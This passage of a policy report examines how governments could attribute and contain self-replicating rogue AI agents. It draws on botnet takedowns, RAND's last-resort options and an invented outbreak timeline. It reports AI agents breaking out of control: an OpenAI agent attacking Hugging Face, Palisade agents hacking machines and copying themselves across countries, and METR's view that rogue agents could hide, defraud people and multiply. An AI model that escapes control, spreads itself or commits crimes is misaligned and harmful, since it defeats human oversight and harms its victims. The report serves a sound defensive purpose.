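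Lawyers also disagree about what a government has to know and do. Some think it is enough that the government should have known about the attack, while others require actual knowledge. Under the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), an influential but non-binding study, a state must take feasible steps to stop a seriously harmful operation from its territory, but most of the experts who wrote it rejected a general duty to prevent such operations in advance. On that view, a country would have no duty to search for infected TV boxes before somebody reported them.

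Responsibility is also hard to assign by territory when an agent is distributed. If 6,000 infected machines are spread across 40 countries, each government's duty covers at most the machines within its borders, and shutting those down might make little difference. The developer's country may have no infected machines at all.

International law does not decide whether a company or its staff broke national law. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, asks why prosecutors have not charged OpenAI under the US computer crime law, and compares the case with the Morris worm, another experiment that escaped. The comparison is weak on intent. An American appeals court upheld Morris's conviction in 1991 because he had intended to access other people's computers, even if he had not intended the damage. OpenAI says that its agents' actions were unintended, so prosecutors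 would have to prove intent in another way, although a victim suing for negligence would not have to prove it.

### The cost of each mistake

Schneier also writes that if a Chinese company's model had attacked Hugging Face, "this would be an international crisis", even though the technical facts could have been identical. If officials had blamed China during the five days between Hugging Face's disclosure and OpenAI's announcement, they would have accused the wrong country and weakened any later accusation that was true.

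If a government blames the wrong country, sanctions or a counterattack would punish people who had done nothing, and the accused government might retaliate. It would also be less likely to share logs or disconnect infected machines, which is the help that victims of a stray agent most need. International law normally permits countermeasures (otherwise unlawful acts of retaliation) only against a state that really is responsible, so a government that guesses wrongly could break the law itself.

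Accepting "rogue AI" as an explanation too quickly is also risky. A state could release an agent with a list of targets and no way to receive orders, then say that it had escaped from a laboratory. If other governments accepted this without evidence, the state would gain an easy way to attack them, and other states would copy it. Victims might also stop looking for a human operator who was preparing another attack.

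The excuse that an agent escaped is easier to judge if outsiders can check it. A government whose agent has escaped can hand over the original instruction and the logs, warn other victims and help to stop the copies. Refusing to do so would be suspicious, though a government might also refuse because it wants to protect military secrets. Partial access helps less. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. OpenAI's own report describes related behaviour by its agents as early as May, outside the period the independent reviewers were asked to assess.

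A government that excuses itself by saying an agent is running from its territory without permission also admits that it knows about the agent. Where due diligence applies, it must then take reasonable steps to stop the agent, and failing to do so would be a breach even if the agent escaped by accident.

How sure a government should be depends on what it plans to do. Let F be the harm done by acting against an innocent state and M the harm done by failing to act against a guilty one. Acting is expected to do less harm than not acting when the probability of guilt is above F / (F + M). If sanctions against an innocent state would do nine times as much harm as failing to sanction a guilty one, the threshold is 90%. A private request for logs does little harm if the suspicion is wrong, and if F is only a ninth of M for that request, the threshold is 10%. In the invented attack on the university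 laboratory, the more cautious estimate put the odds that a Chinese state operator was responsible at about 1 to 7, or 12.5%. That would justify the request but is far below the threshold for sanctions.

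## Responding when copies are already running

Once a replicator is spreading, responders have to remove copies faster than it makes new ones. They can do most of this work without knowing who started the replicator. Past botnet takedowns suggest which parts could go well and which could take years.

### The order of work

A response has five steps:

1. Contain: disconnect infected machines from the network and block the route by which copies reach new ones, but leave the machines switched on.
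2. Preserve evidence: copy the memory of a few infected machines, then their disks. Memory may hold the prompt, access keys and recent commands, and switching a machine off erases it.
3. Cut supplies: revoke the keys, close the rented computing accounts, and ask the sites that host the weights to block them.
4. Clean: reinstall each machine, fix the flaw that let the copy in, and change every password stored there before reconnecting it.
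5. Watch for return: keep decoy machines online and search for the same keys, prompts and traffic.

Containment comes first because the copies can spread to more machines with every hour of delay. Responders need some evidence before they cut off the copies' accounts and download sites, because a captured copy may reveal which ones the others use. If they clean machines before fixing the flaw that let the copies in, copies elsewhere can infect those machines again. Some machines, such as a hospital's patient monitors, can't go offline, so responders would have to restrict them to the connections they need.

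Police usually seize a botnet's servers all at once, because an operator who loses one may move the rest. A replicator that can change its methods might react the same way without an operator, which is a reason to cut all its supplies together. But coordinating the cuts takes time. If copies double every four days, waiting two days leaves about 41% more of them. If they double every hour, waiting six hours leaves 64 times as many, so it is better to cut each supply as soon as somebody finds it.

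Monitoring for hidden copies should last longer than most organisations would like. Suppose a hidden copy tries to spread once a week, and decoys and alarms catch one attempt in ten. The copy would have a 26% chance of going unnoticed for 90 days and about a 5% chance for 200 days.

Containment may be difficult on a national scale. In RAND's exercise with an unknown attacker, players wanted to disconnect the most vulnerable infrastructure first but didn't know which systems those were. Smith and colleagues report that players also questioned whether the US government could shut down company-owned machines on a wide scale. A government could list the most vulnerable systems and agree on contacts with the companies before an attack, at little cost.

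### What changes with the operator

None of the five steps requires attribution. Arrests, sanctions and public accusations do, and so does asking the operator to call the copies off.

| Operator | What to add to the five steps | Who can help most | Mistake to avoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| A criminal | Seize servers and money, and make arrests | Police, hosting companies and banks | Leaving the criminal free to rebuild |
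| A state | Watch a few sensitive machines for orders, warn likely targets, and consider sanctions once the evidence is strong | Intelligence services and allied governments | Accusing a government on the basis of the model's origin |
| A company whose test escaped | Obtain the original instruction, the logs and any way of stopping the copies | The company | Relying on the company's own count of copies |
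| Nobody | Keep removing copies, and watch for longer | Internet providers, hosting companies and machine owners | Waiting for orders that never come |

If responders don't know which row applies, they can start the five steps and ask AI companies whether an agent from any of their tests is missing. A company that recognises its own agent could save the responders days of work.

### Four botnet takedowns

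Conficker was a Windows worm that appeared in November 2008, weeks after Microsoft fixed the flaw it used. Each infected computer generated a list of 250 web addresses a day and tried to contact them for instructions. The worm's author could generate the same list and needed to register only a few of the addresses.

Security companies, researchers and the organisations that run internet domains formed a voluntary group to register or block the addresses first. Conficker Working Group (2011), a report on their work, says they had no official sponsor. In February 2009 the worm's author responded with a version that, from 1 April, would generate 50,000 addresses a day across more than 100 national and general domains. The group had less than three weeks to organise, and nearly a million computers received the new version before the group could stop it.

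Some national domain operators would not block addresses without a court order. *Conficker Summary and Review* (Piscitello, 2010) points out that when the list of addresses changes daily, even a one-day wait for a court can hinder the response. The new version of Conficker could also pass files directly between infected computers, so blocking addresses was no longer enough to isolate them.

The group largely kept the author from using the botnet but didn't clean most of the machines. The worm accepted only code signed with the author's secret key, so defenders who received its requests could not reply with code to delete it. About seven million computers were infected in October 2009. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) reports that nearly a million were still infected six years after defenders took over the addresses. If the two counts are comparable, the number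 of infected computers halved roughly every two years.

National clean-up campaigns seem to have made little difference. The Register (2015) quotes the same researchers as finding no evidence that the leading ones had an effect. Asghari and colleagues suggest that some internet providers didn't act because they saw little danger in a neutralised botnet. But about 284,000 of the machines also carried GameOver Zeus, which left their owners exposed to other criminals.

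GameOver Zeus, which stole banking passwords, had no single command server. Infected computers kept lists of one another and passed orders along. In June 2014 the FBI, police in other countries and security companies inserted machines they controlled into those lists, so that the infected computers communicated with the defenders' servers instead of one another. American courts authorised the FBI's part. About six weeks later, the US Justice Department reported that nearly all the active machines were out of the criminals' control, although the number of infections had fallen by only 31%. By then criminals had released a new version. The alleged leader, Evgeniy Bogachev, was never arrested.

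The Emotet botnet spread through email and installed other criminals' malware. In January 2021, police in eight countries took over its servers and used them to send infected computers an update written by German police. The update removed Emotet on 25 April but left any other malware in place. Emotet returned in November with help from another botnet, TrickBot.

The US government says hackers working for China used spyware called PlugX. One version spread through USB drives and kept contacting a server address its operators had abandoned. The French security company Sekoia took over the address and found that the malware could be commanded to delete itself. French police led an international clean-up, and American judges issued nine warrants for the US part, from August 2024 to January 2025. Since a 2016 change to US court rules, one judge can authorise remote searches of hacked computers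 in many districts. Before using the delete command, the FBI tested it to check that it did not damage anything else.

| Takedown | Authority | Machines cleaned | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conficker, from 2009 | Voluntary agreements, with court orders in some countries | No total for the group's own efforts | Nearly a million infections after six years |
| GameOver Zeus, 2014 | US court orders and foreign police powers | 31% of infections within about six weeks | Hundreds of thousands of infections, and a new version |
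| Emotet, 2021 | Police powers and court orders in eight countries | No reliable total; 1.6 million computers had been infected in the previous ten months | Other malware, and operators who rebuilt it |
| PlugX, 2024–25 | French-led operation; nine US warrants | About 4,258 computers and networks in the United States | Infected USB drives, and machines in countries that did not take part |

iTnews' *Conficker Working Group identifies successes and failures* reports that the inability to identify Conficker's author was considered a key failure. The group still prevented that author from using millions of machines, which is good evidence that containment can succeed without attribution. Emotet's return shows what can happen when the people behind a botnet remain free.

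### What carries over to a replicator

The GameOver Zeus operation is encouraging because it succeeded even though there was no central server to seize. But it depended on infected computers accepting lists that defenders could alter. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* notes that each copy in Palisade Research's test carried its own weights and needed nothing from outside once the transfer was complete. Defenders would have no list to alter and would have to find each copy separately. A model split across 15 TV boxes would be more vulnerable, because blocking traffic between the boxes would stop it running.

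The clean-ups of Emotet and PlugX relied on Emotet accepting updates and PlugX having a command to delete itself. A replicator might have neither feature. Its copies might also differ from one another. Palisade's agents transferred the weights in several ways and put their files in different folders, so a removal tool searching for one file name would miss many copies. It would have to look for behaviour, such as a machine that has a newly installed model and has started scanning its neighbours.

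Responders could try sending copies a message telling them to stop, after testing it on captured ones. Even if nine out of ten copies obeyed, the rest could keep spreading, and the message might lead them to hide.

Conficker's author took about three months to go from 250 addresses a day to 50,000. A replicator that can write code might change its methods within hours, so responders should expect any single block to stop working. They would do better to concentrate on things the replicator cannot easily replace, such as processors with enough memory or, if it is API-based, a working account with an AI company.

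The Conficker group also shows the limits of relying on volunteers. At first, one company registered 500 addresses a day at its own expense. Participants later recommended hiring two or three people to manage the work and planning for a long campaign, because volunteers get tired. An AI outbreak could last longer than volunteers can keep working, so governments should pay for some of these staff in advance.

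### Hidden groups and slow replicators

According to a summary on Longterm Wiki, METR argued in a 2024 analysis that shutting down rogue agents would be impractical because they could spread their work across hidden groups of machines. It also found no decisive barrier to such agents multiplying to thousands or even millions of human-equivalents. METR thought they could earn money from email fraud and obtain computing power without a legal identity.

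This view has a good case behind it. Police would have to find each group, and the surviving groups could use their income to replace the lost ones. The Conficker worm survived on nearly a million machines even though nobody was directing it and it couldn't devise new ways to hide.

Conficker persisted partly, however, because nobody had much reason to remove it completely once defenders had cut its author off from most of the infected machines. A replicator that was still committing crimes would give banks, internet providers and police stronger reasons to act. It also couldn't grow without exposing itself, because breaking into machines creates traffic, fraud creates victims, and renting thousands of processors creates bills.

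Defenders also don't have to find every copy, since a population shrinks once the average copy leaves fewer than one successor. The speed of the decline depends heavily on how far below one the average falls. If a generation takes four days and each copy leaves an average of 0.9 successors, 10,000 copies would take almost a year to fall to about one, compared with less than two months at 0.5 successors.

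This reasoning is strongest for a replicator on cheap devices, which has to keep breaking into new ones to replace those it loses. It is much weaker for a few agents that rent processors through a front company, pay their bills and do not try to grow. METR is probably right that authorities could not reliably find every such group. Authorities have a better chance of keeping the groups small, by checking who rents large amounts of computing power and tracing the money. Whether that is good enough depends on how much harm a small group could do. A hundred copies able to help make a biological weapon would be an emergency, whereas email scams run by the same number would be a police matter.

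### RAND's last-resort options

The RAND study *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) considers what the United States could do if a rogue AI had spread around the world and threatened humanity or the survival of the government. It covers three options the country might be able to carry out quickly and alone: nuclear explosions in space, a shutdown of the internet, and software that hunts the AI. It leaves out more limited measures, such as cutting power to particular data centres.

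A nuclear explosion high above the ground produces an electromagnetic pulse, which can send damaging voltages through wires and circuits. At its strongest, the pulse could produce 500 volts in a one-centimetre antenna. But a windowless building with metal siding would reduce the pulse's field tenfold, and large data centres may have similar protection. Nobody could know how well such an attack would work without trying it.

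Each explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Vermeer estimates that it would take 50 to 100 explosions to cover the mainland United States and about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land. The pulses could cripple the power grids that people would need to survive and fight back, while the AI might restore itself from backups. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the explosions for the start of a nuclear war and retaliate.

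To shut down the internet, the government could attack the systems that direct its traffic. One target is the domain name system, which turns names such as web addresses into the numbers computers use. Twelve organisations, nine of them based in the United States, run its 13 root servers. If all 13 stopped, most name lookups would probably fail after about a day, as stored copies of the servers' records expired. People would struggle to use the internet, but an AI could keep a list of the numbers and continue using it.

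Another target is the system that large networks use to direct data between them. The government would need control of nearly all the biggest network companies, many of them foreign. Physically cutting the connections would be even harder, because there are more than 1,000 exchange points and about 600 undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 busiest exchange points and some important groups of cables could disrupt most traffic, but not all.

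Any internet shutdown would disrupt banking, emergency services and many other services. It would contain the AI but not remove it, and people would then have to organise the removal without the internet. A complete shutdown would cut an API-based replicator off from its model, but closing its accounts would do the same with far less disruption. A weight-based replicator could keep running on machines it already had.

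The third option is to release software that spreads the way the AI does. One version, which the study calls digital vermin, would use up the computing power the AI needs. Another, a hunter/killer AI, would look for copies and delete them. The hunter could run on whole data centres, while the rogue AI would be limited to stolen machines. But a hunter with enough freedom to win might itself escape human control, and restrictions strong enough to prevent that could make it too weak to win.

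The Welchia worm, released in 2003, is a small precedent for a hunter/killer AI. It removed another worm, Blaster, and tried to install Microsoft's fix, but it generated so much traffic that it disrupted many networks itself. A hunter/killer AI would be far more capable, and its mistakes could be worse.

Vermeer thinks the hunting software is more likely to work than the other two options, but calls it highly speculative. He concludes that none of the three is reliable, and that governments should prevent such a crisis and plan joint responses in advance. His doubts are convincing, and for any replicator that current evidence suggests is possible, the electromagnetic pulse and the internet shutdown would almost certainly do more harm than the copies.

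### Copies in several countries

Palisade's chain left copies in four countries, from Canada to India. The Decoder reports that the agent moved between countries as easily as between neighbouring machines, but Palisade thinks shutting it down would be a jurisdictional nightmare. An American warrant would not authorise the FBI to delete the copy in India, and Indian police would need their own legal basis.

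The PlugX operation is a useful precedent because the French shared the method and each country decided whether to use it on its own machines. This respects national law but leaves gaps wherever a government has no suitable law or doesn't respond. The Budapest Convention, a treaty on computer crime that China and Russia haven't joined, requires its members to have a contact available at all hours and lets them ask one another to preserve data quickly.

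The United States and China therefore need another way to communicate. On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the US government announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" between the two countries. China's statement called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Axios reported that the next exchange was due by November. By early October, the visible result was this plan for more talks.

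A channel like this could save a lot of time if a Chinese laboratory's agent appeared on American machines, or the reverse. Officials could ask whether the agent was a test, exchange samples and agree on which accounts to close. But the other government may not answer. In February 2023, after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The two governments could make an answer more likely by running regular drills, giving technical staff direct access, and agreeing that a warning about an escaped agent is not an admission of legal fault.

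### Emergency shutdown powers

Two American bills from July 2026 would give the government more power to stop a model. One is the FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, which the blogger thezvi says in *AI #179 Part 2* contains a new emergency shutdown authority. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would enforce the Act. Thezvi had not yet read the bill in full, but warned that if the Under Secretary chose not to enforce it, nobody else could, because it would permanently override state laws.

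The AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, is narrower. It would require large AI companies to be able to stop running a model, or cut off customers' access to it, on request or in a crisis. The maximum fine would be about $20 million a day, which thezvi thinks a large company could afford if the alternative was to stop selling its model. Coverage would also depend on a model's past revenue, so a new model would not be covered at first, when its developer knew least about it.

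Neither bill could do much about weights that people have already downloaded. The Kill Switch Act applies only to models that a company hosts. It could stop a replicator that used an American supplier's API, unless the replicator could switch to a second account with a foreign supplier.

Governments already have some relevant powers. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, with fines for refusing. That could end official distribution in Europe but would not remove copies from private machines. In the United States, a law from the 1930s lets the president close communication facilities during a war or the threat of one, though nobody has tested whether it would justify an internet shutdown. According to thezvi, the US government has also used export controls to temporarily shut down access to Anthropic's Fable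 5.

A power narrower than any of these would be more useful in an outbreak. Judges could approve standard orders in advance for blocking a named file, preserving an account's records or isolating a rented server, with a review within a few days. This would reduce the kind of delays the Conficker group faced without giving officials a general right to switch off AI services.

### An invented outbreak, from first hour to first month

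In the earlier example, a university technician finds an unfamiliar program on a laboratory's graphics processors. Suppose each copy of the program downloads its weights from a public site and, when it gets stuck, uses a key stolen from a software company to query a commercial model for help.

In the first hour, it is better for the technician to disconnect the machines from the network and leave them running than to switch them off. This stops the copies spreading from the laboratory and keeps the prompt and the key in memory. The university copies the memory of two machines and sends the key and the download address to the national cybersecurity agency. Nobody has to decide yet whether the cause was crime, espionage or an accident.

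By the end of the first day, security companies have found 6,000 infected machines in 40 countries. Two days earlier there were about 4,200, so the number is doubling about every four days. The agency has to decide whether to publish a warning. Two defence contractors are among the victims, and intelligence officers want another day to secretly watch the contractors' machines for orders from an operator. At the current rate, about 1,200 more machines would be infected during that day.

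A reasonable compromise is to keep watching those two machines but publish the flaw and the fix immediately, without naming the contractors. The agency also has the key revoked and the file blocked the same day. At this growth rate, waiting a week to find every other supply would more than triple the number of copies.

On the ninth day, decoy machines record copies breaking in through a different flaw and getting the weights directly from infected machines. Blocking the download therefore no longer stops some copies. The agency publishes a second warning and asks internet providers to isolate homes and offices sending out the weights.

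Suppose infections peaked at 7,200 machines, and each day since then owners and providers have cleaned 10% of the infected machines while new infections have added 4%. After 29 days, about 1,200 infected machines remain, many of them in countries that haven't responded.

The agency now has to decide whether to ask a court for permission to delete copies remotely. The case for deletion is strongest on machines whose owners have ignored several warnings, provided that the tool searches for the harness and leaves lawful copies of the model alone. The agency should test the tool on captured machines first, and let hospitals and factories clean their own machines. For machines abroad, it can offer the tool to other governments, using the incident channel to reach China's.

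The last decision is when to stop. If the number keeps falling at the same rate, it will reach about one in almost four months. A 200-day watch after that would bring the whole response to nearly a year, so the agency should arrange staff and money for that long while the outbreak is still in the news.
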